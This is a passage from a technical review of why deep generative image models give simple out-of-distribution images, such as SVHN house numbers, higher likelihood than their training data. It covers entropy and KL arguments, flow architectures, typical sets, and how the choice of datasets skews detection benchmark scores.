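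The two halves of each dataset come from the same source and should be about equally complex, so complexity couldn't separate their scores the way it can in an OOD benchmark. It spread out the scores within each half and hid the smaller effect of memorization. The improvement shows that compressed size predicts a large part of the model's error, but not that the same division would help detect OOD images, where the two groups often differ in complexity.

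The calibration has limits. Rao and Moyer also tried dividing by the compressed size raised to a fitted power β. The best β for JPEG was 1.08 on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on TinyImageNet, close enough to 1 that the exponent can be left out. For PNG it was 0.49 and 0.78, and for WebP 0.33 and 0.57. They chose JPEG because an attacker would have no good way to fit β, although that choice relies on having seen these fits. The calibration also helped much less with a simpler statistic based on a single draw of noise, where it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.710 to 0.736. They could not apply the calibration to a model that works on an autoencoder's compact representation of an image, as many large image generators do.

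T(x) is a reconstruction error, not a likelihood. For likelihood, Rao and Moyer show only the held-out CIFAR-10 images with the highest and lowest values, and the images with the highest values are simpler.

Work on diffusion models has found the same problem with membership tests. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that existing tests often mistake finely detailed training images for unseen ones, and plain unseen images for training images. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) corrects for an image's difficulty without a compressor. For a fine-tuned model, the method subtracts the base model's error on the same image. Otherwise, it compares the model's errors at neighboring noise levels.

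### Changing an image's complexity

A correlation between compressed size and likelihood doesn't show that one affects the other, since both could depend on a third property, such as contrast. Experiments that alter an image and remeasure its likelihood provide more direct evidence.

Serrà and colleagues took noise images and replaced each block of pixels with its average color, keeping the images at their original size. The blocks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. A width of 1 leaves the noise unchanged, and a width of 32 turns the whole image into one color. The likelihood under Glow rose steadily as the blocks grew, and PixelCNN++ behaved similarly. Because they varied only the block size, Serrà and colleagues infer that complexity plays a major role.

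But averaging also reduces contrast. The average of a block k pixels wide has 1/k the standard deviation of a single pixel, so the standard deviation falls from about 74 brightness levels in the original noise to about 2 with the largest blocks, where every image is close to the same middle gray. Images in the Constant dataset can be any color and still have the highest average likelihood, which suggests that the gray color isn't the whole explanation, but they also have no contrast within the image. Restoring the original contrast after averaging would show how much of the increase in likelihood comes from repetition alone.

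Similar changes have similar effects on photographs. Osada and colleagues simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels and made others more complex by adding noise. In all five normalizing flows they tested, the simpler images mapped to denser parts of the latent space. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, blurred 256 by 256 portraits and found that blurring always raised their likelihood under a diffusion model, and that stronger blur raised it more. They also report a 97% correlation between likelihood and the image's information content, measured by PNG size. That figure pools 192 images at each of seven blur strengths, from none to very strong, so it has the same weakness as the correlations across datasets.

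Karczewski and colleagues also steered diffusion models toward images of especially high likelihood. The models produced blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although their training sets contained no cartoons.

Lu and colleagues also lowered likelihood by adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN images. Glow's likelihood for them fell from above that of CIFAR-10 to below it. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the total pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which fits a standard deviation of 0.0064 instead. A standard deviation of that size is less than two brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too faint for most people to notice.

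These experiments show that, with the model held fixed, edits that make an image more or less compressible also change its likelihood. They don't isolate compressibility as the cause, because blurring simultaneously removes fine detail, lowers contrast and makes neighboring pixels more alike, and adding noise does roughly the opposite. Contrast may affect likelihood independently. Guth and colleagues found that an image's probability changes little with its overall brightness but falls as the range between its dark and light areas grows.

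## Why simple images receive high likelihood

A simple image takes few bits to describe, and a model trained on other photographs can predict most of its pixels from their neighbors. This explanation of the high likelihoods has the most evidence. Researchers have proposed several others, some of which failed when tested.

### Entropy and the cost of the wrong model

Suppose an OOD source produces image x with probability q(x), and a trained model assigns it probability p(x). An ideal code built from the model spends −log₂ p(x) bits on the image. Because 1/p(x) equals 1/q(x) times q(x)/p(x), the average code length over the OOD images splits into two parts:

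Σ q(x) log₂ 1/p(x) = Σ q(x) log₂ 1/q(x) + Σ q(x) log₂ q(x)/p(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy H(q) is the lowest average code length any model could reach on these images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average number of extra bits the code needs because p differs from q. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The same formula applies to ID images, with the ID source in place of q.

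Here is an example with invented numbers, in bits per dimension:

| Images | Entropy | KL divergence | Average code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| OOD | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The model fits the OOD images much worse, but they get a higher average likelihood because their lower entropy saves more bits than the poor fit adds.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, applied this standard identity to the reversal on pairs such as CIFAR-10 to SVHN, and showed that it holds for continuous densities as well as discrete probabilities. They also extended it from averages to individual images. If the two datasets' code lengths differ by μ on average and have variances that sum to σ², Chebyshev's inequality implies that a random OOD image has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution image with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ².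 In the example, μ is 0.9. If the code lengths in each dataset had a standard deviation of 0.3, σ² would be 0.18 and the probability would be at least 0.78, so likelihood would have an AUROC of at most 0.22.

Nobody knows the entropy of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, but any model's average code length is an upper bound on it. Nalisnick and colleagues measured 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN with a Glow model trained on SVHN, and 2.389 with one trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN's entropy is therefore at most 2.057, and the CIFAR-10 model's KL divergence on SVHN is at least 0.332. The CIFAR-10 model's code length on its own test images, 3.464, is also only an upper bound on their entropy. It is plausible that CIFAR-10 has the higher entropy, and file sizes support this, but these upper bounds don't prove it.

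The identity does not explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles encodes house numbers in so few bits. If a model matched the ID source perfectly, and that source could never produce an OOD image, then p(x) would be zero for every OOD image and the KL divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and concede that imperfect models may be part of the problem.

### What neighboring pixels predict

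Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, tested whether local patterns are enough to produce the high likelihoods. They trained an ordinary PixelCNN, in which each pixel can depend on all earlier pixels, and a local version, in which each pixel can depend only on the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. The local model's images have plausible textures but show nothing recognizable. The table gives average bits per dimension for the models trained on CIFAR-10.

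| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The full model, which also uses the rest of the image, needed 0.13 fewer bits per dimension than the local model on CIFAR-10, about 400 bits per image, but no fewer on SVHN. It still needed 0.99 more bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN. Learning the large-scale structure of CIFAR-10 images therefore affected likelihood much less than the difference in local predictability between the two datasets did. With FashionMNIST as the training set, the local model did slightly better than the full one on MNIST, at 1.49 bits per dimension against 1.50.

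The KL divergence can be small because adjacent pixels tend to have similar values in almost any photograph. What a model learns about them from one dataset therefore carries over to others.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion for Glow in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. They computed a crude score from how much each pixel differs from the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. Across CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, the score's rank correlation with Glow's likelihood was above 0.83. Replacing the score with likelihoods from small Glow models trained on 8 by 8 patches raised the correlation above 0.95. Pooling two datasets of different complexity can inflate these correlations.

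A Fourier experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues separates texture from content more directly. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks more like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, compared with less than 0.05 for the other.

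The architecture also matters. Glow's convolutional layers process small neighborhoods of the image. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, the AUROC for detecting MNIST images with a model trained on FashionMNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81. The new model was a better detector even though it modeled FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

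Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe how flows exploit local patterns. Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist largely of coupling layers. Each layer divides the values into two groups, a and b, leaves a unchanged, and uses it to transform b:

new b = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from a. If the network can predict b from a, the shift cancels most of b. The layer can then multiply the small remainder by a large factor without producing extreme latent values, and the log-likelihood increases by the sum of the s values. In a flat black background, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbors, so s can be large. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well, and that s was largest in backgrounds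 and other patches of uniform color.

They then tried to stop the flow from predicting pixels from their immediate neighbors. In a standard flow, the pixels being predicted (group b) often alternate with the pixels used to predict them (group a), as on a checkerboard. Splitting the image into top and bottom halves instead separated most neighbors, but early layers learned to store information about one half in the other, and later layers could recover it. A third arrangement made that information pass through more layers. With it, a model trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher average likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST, but a model trained on CelebA still rated SVHN slightly higher. Forcing the network's internal signals through a narrow layer gave similar results. Easy prediction from neighbors therefore contributes to the reversal in flows, but preventing it only partly solves the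 problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows detected out-of-distribution images better when trained on 1,792 features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on SVHN features detected CelebA and CIFAR-10 with AUROCs near 1, and flows trained on CelebA features did as well on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Flows trained on CIFAR-10 features detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.73. The raw images have 3,072 dimensions, less than twice as many as the features, so high dimensionality alone is unlikely to have caused the failure on pixels. But the classifier was trained on ImageNet's labels, so its features contain information about objects that a fully unsupervised detector wouldn't have.

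### The latent and Jacobian terms

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term, log p_z(f(x)), and a Jacobian term, log |det ∂f/∂x|, also called the volume term. The latent term is higher when the flow maps the image to a denser region of the latent distribution, and the Jacobian term is higher when the flow stretches the space around the image more. In a coupling layer, the scales s determine the Jacobian term.

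Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by each term of Glow's likelihood. The full likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the Jacobian term and 0.588 with the latent term, so the Jacobian term determined almost the whole ranking. The two terms had a correlation of 0.537 with each other.

One reason is that the latent term varies little in high dimensions. If the latent vectors exactly followed a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the latent term would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02 bits per dimension. Lu and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian term dominates because its variation isn't limited in this way, though they don't claim this is the full explanation.

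The Jacobian term also puts SVHN ahead of CIFAR-10 in ordinary Glow. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the latent term but clearly higher on the Jacobian term. To test whether the Jacobian term was the underlying cause, they trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, which makes the Jacobian term the same for every image. SVHN still got the higher likelihood, so the reversal doesn't depend on a varying Jacobian term.

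Osada and colleagues put the cause in the latent space instead. They propose that flows draw simple images toward its dense regions, and they express this as an inequality:

(ε² / L²) · (1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x))

Here C(x) is the image's compressed size, P(B) is the probability in a ball of radius ε around its latent vector, L limits how much the flow stretches space locally, and C₁ is a constant. As C(x) falls, the right side shrinks, so P(B) or L must grow. A larger P(B) would mean a denser region, and a larger L allows a larger Jacobian term.

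This argument is loose. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a small ball contains almost no probability wherever it lies, so 1 − P(B) stays close to 1 and a change in L alone could satisfy the inequality. Osada and colleagues also based the inequality's right side partly on measurements from one architecture, Glow.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. Simplified images moved to denser latent regions, and the Jacobian term also rose in all three flows where it can vary. This fits the positive correlation between the two terms in Lu and colleagues' results. The experimenters also report that the latent term was least sensitive to complexity in Glow and most sensitive in constant-volume Glow and another flow with a fixed Jacobian term, where all differences in likelihood must come from the latent term.

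The two papers agree on most of the measurements, but the measurements don't support latent density as the general cause. Osada and colleagues found that Glow maps both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images to about 55.4 from the origin, the distance expected for Gaussian samples in 3,072 dimensions (√3,072), so SVHN doesn't occupy a denser region than CIFAR-10. They argue that SVHN images would have landed farther out if they had been more complex, and that their simplicity happened to pull them back to the same distance.

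The flow's design also affects how the likelihood divides between the latent and Jacobian terms. With a uniform latent distribution, the latent term would be the same for every image, and the Jacobian term alone would determine the ranking. The split shows how a particular flow represents the preference for simple images, but it doesn't explain the preference.

### Pixel variance and the small-noise test

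Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that SVHN gets high likelihood because its pixel values vary less. They approximated the model's log-likelihood by a quadratic function around an average image x₀. If the OOD and ID datasets have the same average image, the difference between their expected log-likelihoods is roughly

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)]

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, ∇² log p is the curvature of the log-likelihood and the Σs are the covariance matrices of the pixel values. If the log-likelihood curves downward from a peak, a dataset that varies less stays closer to the peak and scores higher.

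Nalisnick and colleagues showed that for constant-volume Glow, only the variances in each color channel determine which dataset receives higher likelihood, whatever the model's weights. Summed over the 1,024 pixels, the red, green and blue variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Lower variance leads to higher likelihood, so SVHN should score higher. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance. They also reduced the variance of both datasets by moving pixel values toward middle gray, and the likelihood of both rose.

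"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" calls its approximation crude. It is accurate only near x₀, the average image, and real images lie far from that point. The difference in variance between the two datasets is also small. If SVHN differed from CIFAR-10 only in having lower contrast, its entropy would be about 0.16 bits per dimension lower, but Glow's code lengths differ by 1.075 bits per dimension.

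Lu and colleagues added faint noise to SVHN, which tests the variance account. The noise left SVHN's pixel variance at about 0.0503, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the account predicts that SVHN should have kept its higher likelihood. Instead, Glow assigned the noisy images lower likelihood than CIFAR-10.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports a similar experiment with noise standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.02. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC for detecting noisy SVHN images rose steadily with the noise level and approached 1 at standard deviations above about 0.01.

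They explain the result by entropy. Their bound implies that noisy images have an entropy, in bits per dimension, of at least

½ log₂(2^(2H) + 2πeσ²)

where H is the entropy of the clean images in bits per dimension and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in brightness levels. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.0105 is about 2.7 brightness levels. The noise term alone then makes the bound about 3.46 bits per dimension, which is Glow's average code length for CIFAR-10. Above that point, noisy SVHN must have the lower average likelihood however well the model fits it. This agrees closely with where the measured AUROC approaches 1.

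Lu and colleagues saw the reversal with less noise, at a standard deviation of about 0.0064, where the noise term guarantees only about 2.75 bits. The rest must come from SVHN's own entropy and from the KL divergence. A large KL divergence would make sense, because a model of smooth photographs predicts random variation between neighboring pixels badly.

Lu and colleagues used Glow, but the mathematical prediction about variance is for constant-volume Glow. Repeating the test on constant-volume Glow would settle whether the prediction holds. Osada and colleagues' results suggest that it would fail there too. When they added weak noise to 8 or 16 small patches of a CIFAR-10 photograph, at most a quarter of the image, constant-volume Glow mapped some images so far from the origin that the researchers had to cap the plot.

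The graying experiment shows that low contrast can still raise likelihood. In a continuous model, halving each value's distance from middle gray lowers the entropy by exactly one bit per dimension, so entropy and variance explain the result equally well.

### High density without samples

A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns SVHN images high likelihood but never generates anything like them. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) describe this combination as a paradox in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*.

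In their paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues explain how an input can have high density under a model that almost never generates it. A Gaussian's density is highest at its center, but in many dimensions the region near the center has so little volume that samples almost never fall there. They fall in a thin shell, called the typical set, about √d standard deviations from the center, where d is the number of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the log-density is about 0.72 bits per dimension higher at the center than in the shell. A similar effect may explain why an all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried with a FashionMNIST model, even though the model never generated one.

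The Glow measurements allow a rough estimate of the total probability that the CIFAR-10 model assigns to typical SVHN images. SVHN's entropy is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, so there are at most about 2^6319 such images. At 2.389 bits per dimension, the model gives each one a probability of about 2^−7339. Their total probability is therefore at most about 2^−1020, even though each one has a higher probability than a typical CIFAR-10 image. The exponent is approximate because the estimate treats all SVHN images as having average likelihood.

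Typical sets explain why the model doesn't generate simple images, but not why it gives them high density. In one explanation, Kamkari and colleagues argue that a region can have high density but little total probability when the data lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly over one region, and 2^−1000 of it over a second region that is half as wide in 2,000 directions. The second region has 2^2000 times less volume, so its density is 2^1000 times higher, yet the model would practically never generate an image from it. Smooth images fit this description because their neighboring pixels change together, which leaves few directions in which the image can vary freely.

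For continuous data, such a thin region has low entropy, so this explanation is consistent with the KL decomposition unless the region is infinitely thin. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the decomposition does not apply directly to models confined to a lower-dimensional surface. They cite one such model, trained on FashionMNIST, that correctly assigned lower likelihood to MNIST.

Other researchers blame estimation error. On this view, the true CIFAR-10 distribution has little or no density at images of house numbers, and a model that assigns them high density is wrong. Typical sets would then be irrelevant, because they explain how a correct density can be high where samples are rare. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the same choice between typical sets and miscalibrated models. It also notes that certain energy-based models do assign these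 outliers lower likelihood, but reports experiments in which the same models' densities were inaccurate away from the training data. A correct ranking therefore doesn't show that a model has estimated the density well.

Training does little to stop a model from assigning high likelihood to OOD images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and finite training set, another density exists that has the same value on every training image but is as high as desired on any finite set of OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

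The estimate for SVHN shows that training provides little incentive to lower the likelihood of SVHN-like images. If the CIFAR-10 model's probability for all such images were set to zero and redistributed among the rest, the likelihood of each CIFAR-10 image would rise by a factor of about 1 + 2^−1020, which is too small to detect in any training run. Conversely, a model that assigned half its probability according to a good model of SVHN would need at most one extra bit per CIFAR-10 image, out of more than 10,000. A model can therefore be nearly optimal on CIFAR-10 and still be badly wrong about the density of SVHN images.

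### Which explanations are compatible

The entropy identity holds for every pair of model and benchmark, so it can't conflict with an account of how a particular model learns. Local pixel patterns explain why the KL divergence stays small, and low-dimensional structure is a geometric description of low entropy. The typical-set explanation is compatible with all of these.

The typical-set and estimation-error explanations differ only on the true density of the distribution CIFAR-10 was sampled from. A finite set of photographs can't show how often, if ever, that distribution would produce a house number. Both explanations are also consistent with the model assigning negligible total probability to SVHN images.

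The evidence is against three stronger claims:

- **Lower pixel variance is enough to explain the reversal.** Faint noise reverses Glow's ranking while leaving the variances almost unchanged.
- **Coupling layers are the sole cause.** PixelCNN and VAEs have no coupling layers and show the same reversal.
- **SVHN scores higher because it lies in a denser latent region.** In ordinary Glow, its latent term is slightly lower than CIFAR-10's.

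Local prediction could also explain why, in Lu and colleagues' retraining experiments, models trained only on the least likely tenth of CIFAR-10 still ranked simple images highest. Even a busy photograph contains many neighboring pixels with similar values, so a model can learn from it to predict pixels from their neighbors, and those predictions work best on smooth images. Lu and colleagues don't endorse this or any other explanation, and they consider it an open question why so many different networks learn the same ranking.

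## How a complexity gap raises or lowers detection scores

Simple images get higher likelihoods, so a likelihood detector tends to do badly when the OOD images are simpler than the ID images and well when they are more complex. The size of the effect depends on how much the two datasets differ in complexity and how much complexity varies within each one.

### From a gap in compressed size to an AUROC

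Suppose a detector treats a small file as a sign that an image is OOD, and suppose compressed sizes follow a normal distribution in each dataset. The AUROC is then the probability that a random OOD image has a smaller file than a random ID image. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. This gives

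AUROC = Φ((μ_ID − μ_OOD) / √(σ_ID² + σ_OOD²))

where μ is a dataset's mean size, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula holds for any normally distributed score, and *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) includes a short proof.

Here are four invented cases, with sizes in bits per dimension:

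| ID mean | OOD mean | Bit ratio | Standard deviation in each dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The AUROC depends on the gap between the datasets' mean sizes relative to their combined spread, not on the bit ratio alone. A ratio of 0.6 gives an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.76 depending on the spread, and a ratio of 0.9 can give as high an AUROC as a ratio of 0.6 if the sizes vary little within each dataset.

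### What file size detects without a model

Serrà and colleagues used compressed size as the OOD score for CIFAR-10, counting larger files as more OOD. The fourth column of the table below shows the results under the opposite rule, calculated by subtracting their figures from 1.

| OOD dataset | Glow likelihood | Larger file means OOD | Smaller file means OOD (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.024 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
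| Omniglot | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.997 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.452 | 0.548 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.452 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.644 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

It is slightly uncertain which compressor Serrà and colleagues used. They name PNG in the table's caption, but another column of the same table matches the results they list elsewhere for FLIF.

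The smaller-file rule, which uses no trained model, scores 0.923 on SVHN and is almost perfect on the grayscale datasets. It is of little use on the natural images from CIFAR-100 to TrafficSign, where it scores between 0.452 and 0.644.

The formula helps explain how a bit ratio as mild as 0.76 can separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 so well. Lin and colleagues report mean PNG sizes that differ by 1.39 bits per dimension. If the sizes in each dataset are normally distributed with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.923 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.69 bits in each, half the gap. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two papers and assumes that both used PNG.

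On the five simplest datasets and on noise, Glow's likelihood gets a detection score within 0.03 of the larger-file rule's. On the five natural-image datasets its score is 0.10 to 0.25 higher, so there the likelihood carries information that file size doesn't. Part of that margin may come from using ID images that Glow had trained on. Serrà and colleagues suggested that a complexity estimate would perform as well or as badly as likelihood. These results fit that suggestion much better for the simplest datasets and noise than for natural images.

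The smaller-file rule has an unfair advantage as a detector because its direction was chosen after seeing the results. An unsupervised detector can't make that choice, and if fixed in advance, the rule would miss every noise image. The rule is still a sound measure of how well file size separates the two datasets without a trained model, since AUROCs of 0.077 and 0.923 describe the same separation. A method designed to repair the reversal on CIFAR-10 to SVHN also has some knowledge of the direction built into it.

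A detector can even exploit the gap without knowing its direction, by flagging images whose files are unusually large or unusually small for ID data. Measure the size of one OOD image and one ID image from the ID mean. The OOD image is farther from the mean exactly when the sum and the difference of the two values have the same sign. If the sizes are normal with equal spreads, the sum and the difference are independent, and the two-sided rule has an AUROC of

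a² + (1 − a)²

where a is the AUROC of the one-sided rule. For SVHN this comes to 0.923² + 0.077², or about 0.86. Such a rule needs only the average file size of the ID images.

### Why swapping the datasets changes the score

If a score ignores the training data, swapping the ID and OOD datasets changes its AUROC from a to 1 − a, so the two AUROCs average 0.5. A likelihood score depends on the training data, but in practice it behaves much like one that doesn't. Bomatter and colleagues report likelihood AUROCs of 0.980 with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and 0.105 with the datasets swapped, for an average of 0.54.

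CelebA and CIFAR-10 overlap much more in file size, and the asymmetry is smaller. Bomatter and colleagues obtained a likelihood AUROC of 0.728 with CelebA as the ID dataset and 0.496 with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. CelebA images tend to have slightly smaller files, so the score is again higher when the OOD images are more complex.

The entropy identity explains the pattern. Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the difference in entropy, but the difference in KL divergence usually stays positive because a model fits the dataset it trained on better than the other.

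A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let c be the contribution of the entropy gap and n the contribution of the poorer fit, both divided by the combined spread of the scores. If n, c and the spread are the same in both directions and the scores are normal, the AUROC is Φ(n + c) in the easy direction and Φ(n − c) in the hard one. Values of 0.980 and 0.105 then give n ≈ 0.40 and c ≈ 1.65. The poorer fit alone would give an AUROC of about 0.66, and the entropy gap alone would give 0.95. These assumptions are crude, since the two directions use different models, and c also includes anything else about SVHN that raises its likelihood under both. Still, most of the 0.980 seems to come from a difference between the datasets that is present regardless of which one the model trains on.

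Variational autoencoders show the same dependence on direction, though not in every case. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports that a VAE trained on SVHN has a likelihood AUROC of 0.982 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.213 on constant-color images. A test on CIFAR-10 alone would make the model look like an excellent detector. The model also has an AUROC of 1 on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, even though their average PNG files are only about 26% and 53% as large as SVHN's. Likelihood can therefore still detect a simpler OOD dataset when the model fits the unfamiliar images so badly that the extra bits outweigh their lower entropy.

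Whether a correction for complexity helps also depends on which dataset is more complex. According to *Resultant*, subtracting compressed size from the score changes the gap between the mean scores by the ID dataset's average complexity minus the OOD dataset's, so the gap shrinks when the OOD images are more complex on average.

### Varying complexity within one kind of image

House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in many ways besides complexity. A cleaner comparison varies the complexity of equally unfamiliar images. Osada and colleagues did this by scoring block-averaged noise, like that of Serrà and colleagues, with PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. In Osada's table, high likelihood appears to indicate an OOD image, so the figures here are 1 minus those in the table, to match the usual rule that low likelihood does.

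| Width of the blocks in pixels | AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID | AUROC with SVHN as ID |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.332 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.030 |

None of these images looks like a photograph, but the AUROC falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the blocks widen. The drop occurs at wider blocks for the model trained on SVHN than for the one trained on CIFAR-10. Images with 4-pixel blocks are hard for the CIFAR-10 model to detect but trivial for the SVHN model, as expected if the outcome depends on complexity relative to the ID dataset. Averaging also lowers contrast, so compressibility may not be the only cause.

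Bomatter and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C show a similar effect in photographs. The dataset applies 19 kinds of artificial corruption to CIFAR-10 test images, at several levels of severity, without changing their subjects. With a flow-matching model trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, likelihood detected Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise with an AUROC of 1.00. It scored only 0.20 on Gaussian and zoom blur, 0.26 on defocus and motion blur, and 0.19 on reduced contrast.

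The average over all 19 corruptions was 0.59, but some corruptions scored far higher and others far lower. Likelihood would look perfect on a benchmark with only the four kinds of noise, but would average 0.23 on one with only those four kinds of blur. Glass blur is an exception at 0.84. It moves pixels around locally and can leave rough edges, so it doesn't necessarily simplify an image as ordinary blur does.

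The effect extends beyond images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests likelihood on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers resampled the recordings, which made them smoother as the severity increased. The resampled recordings consistently had higher likelihoods than the originals, and the most severely resampled ones had the highest. The most severe shift was therefore the hardest to detect for a detector that flags low likelihood.

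### How the choice of datasets moves an average

A paper's main score is often an average over several OOD datasets, so the mix of datasets can determine it. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple two-sided test that scores each image by how far its log-likelihood is above or below the ID average. The next table averages their results separately over the five simpler datasets (Constant to SVHN in the table of file-size results) and the five natural-image datasets (CIFAR-100 to TrafficSign). All the averages are calculated from their results for individual datasets.

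| Score | Five simpler datasets | Five natural-image datasets | Noise | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Two-sided test on Glow likelihood | 0.96 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Smaller file means OOD | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

With the same trained Glow model and the same ID images, the two-sided test could average 0.96 or 0.56, depending on which group of datasets the researchers used. With PixelCNN++, the averages are 0.95 and 0.52. In each group, the test with Glow does about as well as the smaller-file rule, which uses no model.

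Which method scores higher also depends on which datasets are in the suite. Plain likelihood scores 0.07 higher on average than the two-sided test on natural images, but more than 0.9 lower on the simpler datasets. Adding roughly one simple dataset for every fourteen natural ones would be enough to make the two methods' average scores equal.

The two-sided formula explains much of this. Given likelihood's AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN, it predicts a two-sided AUROC of 0.848, and Serrà and colleagues measured 0.845. When the one-sided AUROC a is close to 0.5, a² + (1 − a)² is too, so a two-sided test detects little. If the ID and OOD likelihoods have equal spreads, the two-sided AUROC can't fall below 0.5, but the test scored 0.458 on CelebA and 0.472 on FaceScrub. Bomatter and colleagues saw the same problem with CIFAR-10 as ID and CelebA as OOD, and attribute it to CelebA's likelihoods being more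 tightly concentrated than CIFAR-10's. The OOD images' likelihoods are then closer to the ID average than the ID images' are. Nalisnick and colleagues also had this problem with a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on the CIFAR datasets.

Some published evaluations contain only datasets on which a two-sided test should do well. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports large gains for such a test, using SVHN and two synthetic distributions, "constant uniform" and "constant", as OOD data. The suite, which follows earlier papers, includes no natural photographs similar in complexity to the ID data. The gains may be real improvements in the model, but the suite doesn't test whether they would carry over to photographs.

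A single pair can dominate an average even in a large benchmark. In *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021) ran 73 experiments in five groups. Two of their detectors are useful to compare, Glow with the complexity-corrected score S(x) and CFlow, which applies normalizing flows to features from a pretrained image network.

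| Group of experiments | Number | Complexity-corrected Glow | CFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 against the rest | 30 | 0.557 | 0.750 |
| Defective objects | 15 | 0.736 | 0.957 |
| Medical images | 7 | 0.651 | 0.688 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 1 | 0.950 | 0.066 |
| Changes of visual style, such as photographs to sketches | 20 | 0.658 | 0.618 |
| Mean over the five groups | | 0.710 | 0.616 |
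| Mean over the 73 experiments | | 0.636 | 0.741 |

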